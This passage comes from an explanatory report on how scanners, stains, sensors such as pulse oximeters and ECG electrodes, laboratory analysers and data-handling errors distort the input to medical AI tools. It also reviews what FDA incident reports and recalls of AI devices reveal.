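Henriksen, Skrede and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling clinical use of foundation models for computational pathology*, studied a higher-stakes decision. They trained models on the features of eight foundation models to predict whether patients with bowel cancer would have a good or poor outcome, then tested them on 2,875 patients. Most patients had six images. Five came from one slide, which a laboratory in Norway had scanned on five scanners, and the sixth came from another slide of the same tumour, which a UK laboratory had cut, stained and scanned.

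With Hibou-L, the least consistent foundation model, two images of the same patient led to the same prediction about 75% of the time. The figure was 82% with Phikon-v2 and between 85% and 91% with the other six models. The right answer isn't known when a patient's slide arrives, so a doctor who received one prediction couldn't tell if another scanner would have reversed it.

Some of this disagreement comes from differences between the slides rather than the scanners. The six images form 15 pairs, and in five of those pairs the two slides also differ in thickness, staining and the exact cells they contain. The team's second task, predicting whether early bowel cancer had spread to the lymph nodes, avoids this problem because each of the 290 test patients had one slide, scanned on two machines. With features from Virchow2, Virchow's successor, the prediction changed between scanners for about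 20% of patients. The model performed poorly on this task (its AUROC was 0.63), and weak evidence leaves more patients close to the threshold, where a small change in score reverses the result.

### Changing the stain

The effect of staining is harder to isolate than that of the scanner, because a laboratory comparing two staining methods usually cuts neighbouring sections, which contain slightly different cells. *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation* examined both effects in sarcomas (cancers of bone and soft tissue) and in conditions that resemble them. Thiringer and colleagues report that some of the accuracy lost in that study returned when the training data included a few slides with varied staining.

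To compare scanners, the sarcoma team scanned 112 cases, all stained at one hospital, on three makes of machine and trained a separate classifier on each set of images. The team then tested all the classifiers on images from an Aperio scanner. When the training images came from another make, accuracy fell noticeably with four foundation models or older networks but stayed high with two others, TITAN and UNI-v2. One of the four, CONCHv1.5, had been among the most consistent models on the Stockholm slides, so a laboratory can't assume that a model that handled one set of scanners and tissues well will do so with another.

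### Does the hospital outweigh the cancer?

Staining methods and scanners tend to differ between hospitals, so researchers also ask whether a model's features reflect the hospital more strongly than the disease. de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, took 2,000 tiles covering five cancer types and five hospitals or tissue suppliers. For each tile, they found the 50 others with the most similar features. They then calculated a robustness index:

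R = (neighbours with the same cancer type) / (neighbours from the same hospital),

with both counts added up over all 2,000 tiles. If an average tile shared its cancer type with 30 neighbours and its hospital with 40, the index would be 0.75.

Only one of ten foundation models, Virchow2, scored above 1, and it reached only 1.2. Even a model with random features would score about 1, because two random tiles in this collection have the same 21% chance of sharing a cancer type as of sharing a hospital. The formula also counts neighbours from the same slide, which share both cancer type and hospital and so pull the index towards 1.

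A simple classifier using Phikon-v2's features identified the hospital 99.3% of the time but the cancer type only 83% of the time. The hospital also contributed to errors. When a classifier based on similar tiles chose the wrong type of cancer using Phikon-v2, the closest tiles behind the wrong answer came from the patient's own hospital more than 95% of the time, compared with the roughly 20% expected if the hospital had no influence. This check covered only breast and bowel cancer, which all five hospitals had supplied.

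The index does not separate the effect of scanners from the effects of staining, tissue handling and patients, which also differ between hospitals. The rescanning studies are better evidence of the scanner's effect. Henriksen and colleagues trained a simple classifier to recognise their five scanners on slides from one clinical trial and tested it on slides from another. It identified the scanner correctly between 98.6% and 100% of the time, depending on the foundation model, compared with about 20% for guessing.

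Later tests with more hospitals had similar results. The PathoROB benchmark covers 28 types of tissue and cancer from 34 medical centres, according to *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026). *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) cites an analysis by Kömen and colleagues in which 20 foundation models scored between 0.463 and 0.877 on a revised robustness index, where 1 means fully robust.

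A model's average robustness can also hide the samples it handles worst. *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) measures robustness separately for each sample. Every tile-level model it tested had some samples for which staining, scanning or preparation outweighed the biology, including models in which the biology dominated for the typical sample. Models that scored better on this measure lost less performance when the researchers gave them a misleading shortcut to learn.

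### Larger and newer models

Kömen and colleagues found that models trained on more data tended to be more robust, with a correlation of 0.692. But the evidence from successive versions of the same model is mixed. The table compares de Jong and colleagues' robustness index across hospitals with Thiringer and colleagues' findings across scanners.

| Older and newer version | Robustness index across hospitals | Newer version across scanners |
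|---|---|---|
| Phikon, Phikon-v2 | 0.84, 0.74 | Among the least stable (older version not tested) |
| UNI, UNI2-h | 0.88, 0.93 | No consistent improvement |
| Virchow, Virchow2 | 0.93, 1.2 | As sensitive as the older version, or more so |

Virchow2, trained on 3.1 million slides, ranked first in the test across hospitals but near the bottom in the test across scanners. The tests involve different tasks, which may explain the conflicting results. In the hospital test, the biological signal is strong because breast and bowel tissue are fairly easy to tell apart. The scanner test uses only breast cancer tissue, so a model has to preserve finer differences between patients.

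Larger models are not always more consistent either. On the Stockholm slides, H0-mini, a small model trained to imitate the much larger H-Optimus-0, gave more consistent answers than the original, though its probabilities still shifted between scanners. The most consistent models overall were CONCH and CONCHv1.5, which had learned from images paired with text, but they were not the most accurate. *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle* (Yajnik, Asif and Minhas, 2026) tested twelve pathology foundation models with eleven simulated changes to the images. Pretraining helped, since the foundation models beat older networks, but mid-sized models were at least as robust as the largest. Simulated changes are weaker evidence than real rescanning, as the blood-cell study described earlier showed.

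### Stable answers from shifting features

Some tools give similar results on different scanners. *Generalisation of automatic tumour segmentation in histopathological whole-slide images* tested a model that outlines tumours on slides from five scanners. The model's average Dice score against the reference outlines ranged only from 0.829 to 0.846.

*Real-world deployment of a fine-tuned pathology foundation model* (Campanella, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) found similar stability in EAGLE, a model that predicts from a lung cancer slide whether the tumour has a mutation in the gene EGFR. Patients with the mutation need different drugs. On slides from Mount Sinai in New York, the AUROC was 0.870, 0.877 and 0.884 with three makes of scanner. For the 224 slides scanned on all three, the correlation between scores from any two scanners ranged from 0.828 to 0.935. But *Pathology Foundation Models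 are Scanner Sensitive* (2025) found that other foundation models' predictions of the same mutation did depend on the scanner.

Features can shift a long way without changing the answer, because the final model uses only some of the information in them. Suppose that it uses two features, *n* for irregular nuclei and *p* for pinkness, and that

score = 2*n* + 0.1*p*.

A new scanner that raises *p* by 3 changes every slide's features substantially but raises its score by only 0.3. As with device A, the AUROC stays the same. If the threshold is 1, a slide that goes from 0.5 to 0.8 keeps its result, and only slides that scored just below the threshold get a different one. Real models use far more features, so there are more ways for the features to change with little effect on the score.

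Combining patches helps too. *UWarp* (2025) compared a breast cancer model's predictions for 50 slides on five scanners. The predictions agreed better across scanners for whole slides than for small patches. If a scanner raises the scores of some patches and lowers the scores of others, the changes largely cancel out when the patches are combined, but a change that affects every patch in the same direction remains.

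Training determines how much weight the final model gives to pinkness, and that weight can be too large. Henriksen and colleagues tried making the features of the same tissue more alike across scanners during training, but this alone improved the agreement between predictions only modestly and inconsistently. They suggest that later stages of a model can amplify small remaining traces of the scanner if those traces help it fit the training data. The similarity of the features therefore doesn't determine whether the diagnoses match. A later section covers the training method that worked better.

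A stable AUROC and a high correlation don't measure how many patients would get a different result. In one proposed use of EAGLE, patients who score below 0.038 or above 0.995 would skip a rapid laboratory test for the mutation. A scanner that added 0.02 to every score would leave both measures unchanged but move everyone between 0.018 and 0.038 across the lower limit. The share of slides whose result changes is more useful to a hospital. The protocol for a prostate biopsy system, *Development and retrospective validation of an artificial intelligence system for diagnostic assessment*, commits its researchers to reporting that share for every pair of scanners, using 287 slides scanned on five machines and 503 scanned on two.

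## What happens when a sensor misreads or the data are recorded wrongly?

When a slide scanner distorts colours, the distortion appears in the image, and someone can compare that image with another scanner's. A bedside sensor often sends the AI a single number, which can look plausible even when it is wrong. For example, a sensor might report an oxygen level of 92% when the patient's true level is 89%.

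### How skin tone affects an oxygen reading

A pulse oximeter is a clip, usually worn on a finger, that estimates oxygen saturation, the share of haemoglobin in the arteries that is carrying oxygen. It shines red and infrared light through the finger. Haemoglobin absorbs the two colours differently depending on whether it carries oxygen. The amount of light that gets through rises and falls with each heartbeat, and the device calculates

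R = (pulsing red / steady red) / (pulsing infrared / steady infrared).

A pulse oximeter calculates a ratio, R, from the pulsing and steady parts of the red and infrared light it detects. It converts R to an oxygen saturation using a curve that the manufacturer worked out by testing volunteers' blood. This method cancels out the effect of skin pigment only imperfectly. In theory, if pigment blocks half the red light, the pulsing and steady red signals both halve, and R stays the same.

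Martin, Doidge and colleagues (2026), in *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters*, tested five fingertip models that the NHS had supplied to COVID-19 patients at home. They compared 11,018 readings from 903 patients in 24 English intensive care units against blood samples, and they measured skin tone with an instrument instead of relying on recorded ethnicity. At the same true oxygen saturation, the five models read 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points higher, on average, in patients with dark skin than in patients with light skin.

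Such a small difference can decide whether a patient gets help. The NHS scheme told patients to seek medical help if their reading was 94% or lower. When the true saturation was 92% or lower, between 1.2% and 26.9% of readings for light skin were above 94%, depending on the device model, compared with 7.6% to 62.2% for dark skin. The rate was 2.3 to 7.1 times as high for dark skin. False alarms were less common in patients with darker skin.

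A hypothetical example shows why the effect is so large. Suppose readings follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 points, and on average are correct for light skin but 1.5 points too high for dark skin.

| | Light skin | Dark skin |
|---|---|---|
| True saturation 92%, reading above 94% (missed) | 16% | 40% |
| True saturation 96%, reading 94% or lower (false alarm) | 16% | 4% |

The shift moves readings across a fixed threshold, as happened with device A. The international standard for oximeters could easily miss this shift because it relies on a single measure, the root mean square error. In the example, this error is 2 points for light skin and √(2² + 1.5²) = 2.5 points for dark skin, a modest difference compared with the rise in missed cases. In the real data, Martin and colleagues found no consistent pattern in this measure across skin tones. They also note that the standard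 requires measurements from only 10 people and has no requirements on skin tone.

Critically ill patients often have poor circulation in their fingers, which may have worsened the readings. The study also did not test hospital monitors, the usual source of readings for a bedside AI tool.

### Evidence from hospital records

Most evidence on hospital oximeters comes from studies of past records, which use race or ethnicity as a proxy for skin tone. *Effect of skin tone on the accuracy of the estimation*, a systematic review, found some inaccuracy related to ethnicity in 17 of 18 such studies. In *Clinical Outcomes Associated With Overestimation of Oxygen Saturation by Pulse Oximetry*, 18.3% of Black patients, 20.9% of Hispanic patients and 13.0% of White patients with COVID-19 had at least one oximeter reading of 92% to 96% when a blood sample showed less than 88%. *Racial bias and reproducibility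 in pulse oximetry among medical and surgical inpatients* also found a difference between Black and White patients on general wards in US veterans' hospitals.

Estimates of the size of the problem vary, partly because researchers count cases differently. *Pulse oximetry measurement error, occult hypoxemia, and organ dysfunction* studied 45,519 intensive care admissions and found that oximeters read an average of 1.76 points too high in Black patients and 1.13 points too high in White patients. The oximeters missed low saturation in 3.6% of Black patients and 2.4% of White patients.

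*Analysis of Discrepancies Between Pulse Oximetry and Arterial Oxygen Saturation Measurements*, which covered 87,971 patients, linked low oxygen that the oximeter missed to higher mortality and organ dysfunction. This doesn't prove that the wrong readings caused the harm, because poor circulation can both disturb the reading and make a patient more likely to die.

However, *Performance of pulse oximeters as a function of race* rated the skin pigmentation of 579 patients on a scale and found no clinically significant association between pigmentation and the size of the error. *We have been auditing the wrong layer* (ICCN, 2026), a newsletter for critical care staff, also describes a published critique that attributes part of the reported bias to how the studies were designed. For example, staff usually take blood samples from patients they are worried about, so the samples may not represent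 all patients. The sample and the reading can also be several minutes apart in the records. Martin and colleagues avoided this gap by recording each reading immediately before a routine blood sample.

The choice of oximeter may explain some of the disagreement. *Pulse oximeter performance and skin pigment* (2025) tested 34 oximeters on volunteers whose oxygen was lowered under controlled conditions. ICCN reports that 11 of the 34 read higher, relative to the true value, in people with darker fingers, and that 18 could pass or fail the regulatory tests depending on which volunteers the researchers included.

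### Why subtracting a fixed amount doesn't work

*Racial Disparities in Pulse Oximetry Cannot Be Fixed With Race-Based Correction* (2022) shows that subtracting a fixed amount for each racial group would not fix oximeters that read too high in some patients. Oximeters in its data read 2.60 points too high on average in Black patients, compared with 1.71 points across all patients. But the error also varied with the reading, and the gap between racial groups widened as readings fell. A correction that was right on average would therefore be wrong at low readings, where accuracy matters most. Skin tone also varies widely within each racial group.

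The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is trying to improve the devices themselves. In January 2025 it published draft guidance for manufacturers, *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes*. According to Martin and colleagues, the draft recommends testing each oximeter on at least 150 people with a range of skin tones, taking 20 to 24 paired measurements from each person. MedTech Dive reported that an oximeter shown to work comparably across skin tones should have a label that prominently states this.

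The guidance was still a draft in October 2026, and Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that finalising it is only a second-tier priority for the FDA's 2027 fiscal year. Even a final version would not be legally binding, and it might be too lenient. Martin and colleagues calculate that, at the saturations they studied, the draft would accept a 1.5-point difference across a wide range of skin tones. That is about the largest difference they found, and differences of this size came with many more missed cases.

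### From a wrong reading to a wrong risk

Suppose a hospital uses a model to estimate a patient's risk of deteriorating in the next day. Many such models work with log-odds, which here means the natural logarithm of a ratio: the probability that the patient deteriorates divided by the probability that they do not. In this example, the log-odds fall by 0.2 for each percentage point increase in oxygen saturation.

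A patient has a true saturation of 89% and a true risk of 20%, but the oximeter reads 92%. The calculation has three steps:

1. A risk of 20% means odds of 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25, and log-odds of −1.39.
2. The reading is 3 points too high, so the model subtracts 3 × 0.2 = 0.6, which gives −1.99.
3. Log-odds of −1.99 correspond to odds of 0.137, and a risk of 0.137 / 1.137 = 12%.

If the tool alerts staff when the estimated risk is above 15%, this patient gets no alert. With a smaller error, staff would still be alerted. The estimated risk would be 15.6%, just above the threshold, if the reading were 1.5 points too high, and 18.1% if it were 0.6 points too high.

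Martins, Matos and colleagues (2024) measured this effect in real patients in *Evaluating the Impact of Pulse Oximetry Bias in Machine Learning*. They used 163,396 pairs of oximeter readings and blood samples, taken at most five minutes apart, from 34,252 patients in US intensive care. They trained pairs of models that differed only in whether they received the oximeter reading or the oxygen saturation measured from the blood sample. The models predicted death in hospital and two measures of organ failure.

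When the oximeter read at least 3 points too high, the model that used the blood-sample value had a sensitivity of 63% for predicting death, and the model that used the oximeter reading had a sensitivity of 59%. The oximeter model therefore missed four more of every 100 cases in which the patient later died. When the oximeter read too low, the oximeter model had the higher sensitivity. The AUROC usually changed very little, as with the darker camera described earlier.

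The loss of sensitivity was fairly small, probably because both models also received more than 20 other inputs, including blood pressure, laboratory results and organ-failure scores. A tool that relies more heavily on oxygen readings could lose more sensitivity. Martins and colleagues did not find systematically worse predictions for any racial group, although hidden low oxygen was more common in Black patients. They note that race is an imperfect substitute for skin tone. ICCN points out that nobody has yet measured the effect on an AI tool routinely used in intensive care.

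### How training on the same device can hide the error

A model trained on readings from an oximeter that always reads 3 points too high can work well on that device, because it learns to match a reading of 92% with the risk at a true saturation of 89%. If the hospital then buys an accurate oximeter, the same patient has a reading of 89%. The model treats this as a true saturation of 86% and reports a risk of 31% instead of 20%.

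The error is harder to find when it affects only some patients. In the example, a patient with a true saturation of 92% has a risk of 12%, and one with a true saturation of 89% has a risk of 20%. Suppose that of all the patients with a reading of 92%, four-fifths really have 92% and the rest have 89%. A model trained on these readings learns the average risk:

0.8 × 12% + 0.2 × 20% = 13.6%.

About 13.6% of these patients do deteriorate, so the model appears perfectly calibrated. But it understates the risk for the patients with the wrong reading and slightly overstates it for everyone else. The hospital would have to check the affected patients separately to find the problem.

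Even that check can fail if the oximeter also determines the "correct" answer. Suppose a tool predicts whether a patient's saturation will fall below 90% within an hour. The patient's true saturation drops to 88%, but the oximeter shows 91%. The hospital's records show no drop below 90%, so if the tool gave no warning, an evaluation counts that as correct. ICCN makes a similar argument about audits that compare a model's AUROC between racial groups. If the same faulty readings feed the model and shape the outcomes, equal scores don't prove that the model works equally well for everyone.

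*Contactless Oxygen Monitoring with Gated Transformer* (2022) describes a model that estimates oxygen saturation from a person's breathing and was trained with oximeter readings as the correct values. The oximeter readings were higher on average for Black people than for White people, while the model's estimates for the two groups were more alike. The developers take this as evidence that the model reduces the oximeter's bias, which is plausible because the model doesn't need to shine light through the skin. But any model that cannot detect skin tone would tend to give the two groups similar estimates, and those estimates could still be too high for both. Only blood samples could settle the question, because a test against the oximeter would count a correct estimate of 89% as 3 points wrong if the oximeter showed 92%.

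### Misplaced electrodes and false heartbeats

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity through electrodes on the skin. Three of its traces, called leads, are differences in voltage between the limbs:

- lead I = left arm − right arm
- lead II = left leg − right arm
- lead III = left leg − left arm

Suppose the voltages at one moment are −0.3 millivolts at the right arm, 0.3 at the left arm and 0.7 at the left leg. If a nurse swaps the two arm electrodes, lead I turns upside down, and leads II and III change places.

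| | Correct | Arms swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Lead I | 0.6 | −0.6 |
| Lead II | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Lead III | 0.4 | 1.0 |

Swapping the two arm electrodes during an ECG adds no noise or gaps to the recording, which still passes a basic consistency test because leads I and III add up to lead II. An AI tool would analyse a clean recording of a heart whose electrical activity seems to travel in an unusual direction. Software can catch many of these swaps, though, because an upside-down lead I is unusual when the chest leads look normal.

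A misplaced chest electrode is harder to detect. If it is one rib too high, the trace changes by an amount that could easily be a normal difference between two people. The change can also resemble the mark of an old heart attack. An earlier ECG from the same patient would help, but software given only the new recording can't identify the error with certainty.

Watches and handheld recorders often record a single ECG lead, so the software has no other leads to compare it with. They are commonly used to detect atrial fibrillation, which makes the heartbeat irregular. If the heart beats steadily every 0.8 seconds, and the software mistakes a muscle twitch for a beat 0.3 seconds after a real one, it will record intervals of 0.3 and 0.5 seconds. Several such mistakes can make a regular heartbeat look irregular. A check for noise can reject the worst recordings, but it may miss a brief twitch that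 looks much like a heartbeat.

### A new laboratory analyser

Replacing a laboratory's analyser, the machine that measures substances in blood, can suddenly change a model's input. Hospitals monitor the kidneys by measuring creatinine, a waste product, and a rise of 0.3 mg/dL within 48 hours is a common sign of sudden kidney damage. Suppose a patient's true level rises harmlessly from 1.0 to 1.1, but between the two tests the laboratory switches to an analyser that reads 0.2 higher. The second result will be 1.3, and the apparent rise of 0.3 will set off an alert.

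After two days, both results in each comparison come from the new analyser, so those false alarms stop. But a model that uses the creatinine level itself still receives values that are 0.2 too high. If the new analyser read lower instead, the alert could miss real kidney damage during the changeover.

A simple range check cannot find this error, because 1.3 is an ordinary result. It would catch a mix-up of units, because 1.0 mg/dL of creatinine is 88.4 in micromoles per litre, the other common unit. The laboratory has to test the same blood samples on both analysers before the switch, or use control samples with known values, to find the smaller difference.

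A value can also look normal because it was filled in for a missing measurement. Martins and colleagues replaced missing vital signs and laboratory results with the midpoint of the normal range. This is a practical way to keep patients in a study, but in a clinic it would make a patient with a missing result look healthy. A range check would never reject the substitute, so the software would need to record separately that the result was missing.

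### A clear view of the wrong part of the heart

With ultrasound, the operator's hand determines what the picture shows. One common measurement is the ejection fraction, the share of blood that the heart's main pumping chamber pushes out with each beat:

ejection fraction = (full volume − emptied volume) / full volume.

Software can estimate both volumes from a view that runs along the length of the chamber. If a novice tilts a handheld probe so that the view misses the chamber's tip, the chamber looks too short. Suppose its true volumes are 150 ml when full and 90 ml when emptied, for an ejection fraction of 40%, which is clearly reduced. If the tilted view makes the full volume look 10% too small and the emptied volume 25% too small, the software will calculate

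(135 − 67.5) / 135 = 50%.

The heart now seems to be pumping almost normally. (The percentages are invented, and a different tilt would have a different effect.) The picture may be bright and sharp enough to pass a check for blur or poor contrast. The software also needs a check that recognises the view, though even that may miss a small tilt. An experienced operator would notice that the chamber had an odd shape and move the probe.

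### Errors between the device and the model

Data that a device records correctly can still be corrupted before they reach the model. Medical image files have a header, a block of text and numbers that describes the image. Software needs some of these details to interpret the pixels, including the pixel spacing, which is the distance in the body that each pixel covers. If a CT image has a spacing of 0.8 mm, a nodule 10 pixels wide measures 8 mm. If a program then halves the number of pixels in each direction to save space but doesn't update the header, the nodule is 5 pixels wide and the AI reports it as 4 mm, which could change the patient's follow-up.

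Other measurements on the same image can remain correct. An ejection fraction is a ratio of two volumes, so if every length is measured as half its true value, both volumes come out at an eighth of theirs and the ratio stays the same. One correct output from a tool therefore doesn't prove that the header is right.

Software also has to prepare each image the same way the training images were prepared. Many CT files store brightness as positive numbers, and the header gives an amount to add, often −1,024, to get the standard CT scale. Suppose a model takes values between −1,000 and 400, rescaled to between 0 and 1, with values outside the range set to the nearest limit. Lung tissue at −850 becomes 0.11 and a nodule at 0 becomes 0.71. If the software doesn't add the −1,024, the same lung tissue becomes 0.84 and the nodule is capped at 1. The contrast between them falls from 0.61 to 0.16.

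A person would see at once that this image was too bright, but in an automated system the version that reaches the model may go unseen. Mount Sinai's reversed X-rays, for example, initially went unnoticed. Software can check for many of these errors before the model runs.

| Error | Possible automatic check | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Left and right eyes swapped | Compare the label with the position of the optic disc | A picture filed under another patient's name |
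| Wrong pixel spacing | Compare the body's width with the normal range for the patient's age | Small errors |
| Black and white reversed | Check that the air around the body is black | Close-ups that show no air |
| CT brightness not converted | Check that air is close to −1,000 | Small shifts |
| Red and blue swapped | Check that the retina is mostly red | Milder colour changes |
| Heavy JPEG compression | Look for the edges of the 8 × 8-pixel blocks that JPEG uses | A compressed picture that software later shrank or smoothed |

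The first check would also have caught the workaround in Oslo, where researchers uploaded pictures of one eye under both labels. Detecting heavy compression doesn't restore the lost detail, so the clinic would have to fetch the original file or take another picture. The other errors in the table leave most of the detail intact, so correcting the label, header or colours can repair them, unless software has already cut off out-of-range values.

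Small changes in how data are prepared, such as a new method of shrinking images, may leave no visible sign. A hospital can check for them by keeping a reference file with a known score and running it through the whole system after every software update. If the file used to score 0.42 and now scores 0.57, something in the system has changed. Because this test starts from a stored file, it cannot detect an oximeter that reads too high or an electrode in the wrong place.

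## What do reports of incidents and recalls show about faulty input?

Most of the studies described so far ran AI tools on stored recordings or compared devices in research settings. To find out what has gone wrong in everyday care, researchers also use the reports that regulators collect. In the United States, these go into an FDA database called MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience). Manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused, as well as malfunctions that would be likely to cause either if they happened again. Manufacturers submit more than 95% of the reports, according to RAPS, a society for regulatory staff.

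### What the 82% figure means

Researchers at Macquarie University in Sydney classified 266 reports, submitted between January 2015 and October 2021, about 25 products that use machine learning. According to the university's *AI-enabled medical devices raise safety concerns*, the problem was in acquiring the data the AI needed in 82% of the events, and in the device itself, including its algorithms, in 11%.

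In 203 of the 218 events that make up the 82%, the device failed to capture data, so the figure does not show that bad recordings are the main danger. Machines would not switch on, parts came loose, scans stopped halfway and X-ray arms moved without a command. Only 15 events, or 6% of the total, involved recordings that contained errors. An AI tool cannot misread a recording it never receives, but failures to capture data can still hurt people. Of the 43 events that caused harm, 23 involved extra exposure to X-rays, mostly because staff had to repeat a scan.

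A single model of mammography machine accounted for 184 of the 266 reports. If all 184 were failures to capture data, as the researchers' description suggests, data problems account for 34 of the other 82 reports, or 41%. That is about half their share of all 266 reports.

The 15 faulty recordings included images with artefacts, images with missing parts, and scans in which a known lesion was barely visible. Three of the events involved oxygen readings on patient monitors, and in two of those the manufacturer was still investigating readings that seemed too high. The reports tended to describe the repair, such as recalibrating the device, replacing a worn part or restarting the system, without identifying a cause.

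Another 11 events involved users' mistakes in settings, calibration, positioning or similar tasks. These mistakes can also give software faulty input, and including them brings the total to 26 events, about 10%. Some of the 25 events attributed to algorithms may also have come from faulty input, because a report of a wrong result seldom shows whether the recording or the algorithm caused the error.

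The study also left out devices, such as ordinary CT scanners, that contain no machine learning and only supply data to a separate AI product. If a scanner's settings caused an error in another company's software and the hospital reported the scanner, the event would not be among the 266. Yet much of the radiology and pathology research described earlier examined AI that gets its data from such devices.

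### Harm without a broken part

One patient died after an ultrasound scan failed to show a sudden leak in the mitral valve, which separates the two chambers on the left side of the heart. The scan used Doppler, which detects moving blood from the change in pitch of its echoes. The user had created their own presets instead of using the manufacturer's, and the signs of the leak did not appear. This delayed treatment, though nobody knows how much the delay contributed to the death. The published account does not list the scanner's machine-learning software as a cause, but any AI tool that read the same images would have lacked the same signals.

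In another event, seven patients received more radiation than their doctors intended because a calibration curve in the treatment-planning software was wrong. Such software calculates how much radiation each tissue will absorb from a treatment, based on a CT scan. The curve converts each CT value into an electron density, which is usually relative to water, but someone had defined this curve as absolute density.

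If "absolute density" meant mass per unit of volume, such a mix-up could raise the dose. Dense bone typically has about 1.92 times the mass density of water but only about 1.78 times its electron density. Software that used 1.92 as the electron density would treat the bone as 8% denser than it is, and might strengthen the beam to compensate. Every plan that used the curve would be wrong even if the scans were perfectly accurate, as they were with the unconverted CT files in the previous section. The seven overdoses count as one event, so the number of reports does not equal the number of patients.

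The Macquarie team classed the ultrasound death as a "use problem". Only 18 events (7%) were use problems, but 10 of them (56%) harmed a patient, compared with 33 of the 248 device problems (13%). Use problems were about four times as likely to involve harm (95% confidence interval 2.5 to 7).

Part of this difference may come from the reporting rules. A manufacturer may have to report an X-ray arm that moves by itself even if it touches nobody. A wrong setting that does no damage can easily go unnoticed, so mainly the harmful cases reach the database. Use problems also don't always involve faulty input. Five of the 18 involved people who were having a heart attack when a home ECG device showed a normal rhythm. The device could detect irregular rhythms but not heart attacks, so it could give this result even from a good recording.

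### Why silent errors go unreported

Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, examined 943 MAUDE reports about AI devices from 2010 to 2023. They argue that the database suits devices that break, whereas AI can fail without any malfunction. If a tool gives a patient an 80% chance of having a disease and the patient turns out to be healthy, the tool may still be right, because one in five such patients should be healthy. But if it gives 80% to each of 100 patients and only 30 have the disease, its estimates are clearly too high. MAUDE collects reports one case at a time, and no single case can show this error.

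The same reasoning applies to poor images. Suppose the lamp in a clinic's retinal camera fades, and the software grades a diseased eye as healthy. The camera still takes pictures, and the software still returns a result without an error message. If a doctor finds advanced disease a year later, it may seem to have developed since the screening. Neither the clinic nor the manufacturer has an obvious malfunction to report.

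The Swiss mammography study described earlier found a problem of this kind. A single missed cancer on a Philips image could not have shown that the machine was involved, because the AI tool also missed cancers on images from the other two makers' machines. Researchers saw the pattern only when they compared the results of thousands of examinations.

Even when someone files a report, it may lack the details needed to trace a fault to a device. All 943 reports that Babic and colleagues examined omitted the event's location, and 32% omitted its date. In Scotland, researchers identified the mammography software upgrade as the cause because they knew which machine had made each image and when. They could not have done this with reports that lacked places or dates.

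The categories can also be misleading. One person got a false blood sugar result from an expired test strip, a clear case of faulty input, but the database records it as a malfunction. Another report, filed as an injury, concerned a heart analysis that was wrongly negative. The manufacturer, HeartFlow, later attributed the error to an analyst, not the software.

As in the Macquarie study, most reports concern a few products. A system for identifying microbes and a home blood glucose monitor account for 594 of the 943 reports (63%). The four largest product categories in Babic and colleagues' table contain 776 reports (82%), which contradicts their statement that more than 98% of reports come from fewer than five devices. They warn against treating these products as the most dangerous, since their makers may be more careful about reporting.

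### What recalls add

A company recalls a product after finding a problem serious enough to correct the device or withdraw it. Three recent studies used FDA records to count recalls of AI devices: *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025), *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls* (Chen, Teng and colleagues, 2025), and *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026).

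| | AI devices studied | Recalls found | Most common problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | 950 | 182, affecting 60 devices | Diagnostic or measurement error (109 recalls) |
| Chen and colleagues | 878 | 162 | Software design (68 recalls) |
| Ren and colleagues | 903 | 43 devices | Usage (reported for 12 of the recalled devices) |

The most common problem differs between the studies because they classified different things. "Diagnostic or measurement error" describes what went wrong, but not whether the algorithm, a sensor or an unfamiliar scanner caused it. "Software design" is the manufacturer's explanation. If an AI tool misread images from a new scanner, its maker could reasonably choose "software design", since none of the 42 causes in Chen and colleagues' table refers to faulty input data. The companies were still investigating 37 of the 162 recalls.

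Chen and colleagues found only two recalls attributed to use error, whereas usage was the most common problem in Ren and colleagues' study. The two results are compatible because Chen and colleagues used the cause recorded for each recall, while Ren and colleagues looked for any report of a usage problem with the device, in MAUDE or in the safety notices that manufacturers issue in Europe. Such a report may have been unrelated to the recall.

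Devices with a reported usage problem had an estimated 3.3 times the recall risk of other devices. The 95% credible interval, the range that probably contains the true value, runs from 0.97 to 10.7, so the data are compatible with no difference. Ren and colleagues suggest that usage problems may arise when hospitals use a device in conditions unlike those in which its maker developed it. This would fit the evidence on acquisition shift, but the codes they used do not record the conditions of use.

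Of the 43 recalled devices, 22 had no matching incident report or safety notice. Ren and colleagues matched records by the names of devices and manufacturers, so they may have missed some. Even so, a hospital checking these sources would have found no warning for about half of the recalled devices. The list of 43 comes from an earlier study, *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, so the two studies do not confirm each other.

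Lee and colleagues found that 43% of recalls of AI devices came within a year of clearance, about double the figure for all devices cleared by the same route. The comparison is of how early recalls came, not how often manufacturers recalled devices. A spokesperson for the US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it could not confirm the study's numbers. The study also excluded software updates that companies did not label as recalls, so it would not count a vendor that corrected its tool for a new scanner in an ordinary update.

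### Reuters' review and the manufacturers' replies

Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026) found at least 1,401 reports, filed between 2021 and October 2025, about devices on the FDA's list of products that use AI. Only about 115 of them (8%) mentioned software, algorithms or programming.

The most serious reports concern TruDi, a system that shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations. The FDA received eight unconfirmed reports of malfunctions or injuries in the roughly three years TruDi was on the market before its maker added AI in 2021. It has since received at least 100. The reports describe injuries to at least 10 people from late 2021 to November 2025. Most of these injuries allegedly happened after the system gave a surgeon the wrong position for an instrument. Two patients who had strokes are suing and claim that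 the AI contributed.

Integra LifeSciences, which now owns TruDi, told Reuters that there is "no credible evidence" of a causal link between TruDi or its AI and any alleged injury. Reuters cautions that the reports may be incomplete and are not designed to establish causes. The increase in reports could reflect more operations, more willingness to report, or a worse product. The advertised AI feature identifies parts of the anatomy and plans a path between two points. An instrument could also appear in the wrong place because the system had not lined up the patient's head correctly with the scan, which would be an input error.

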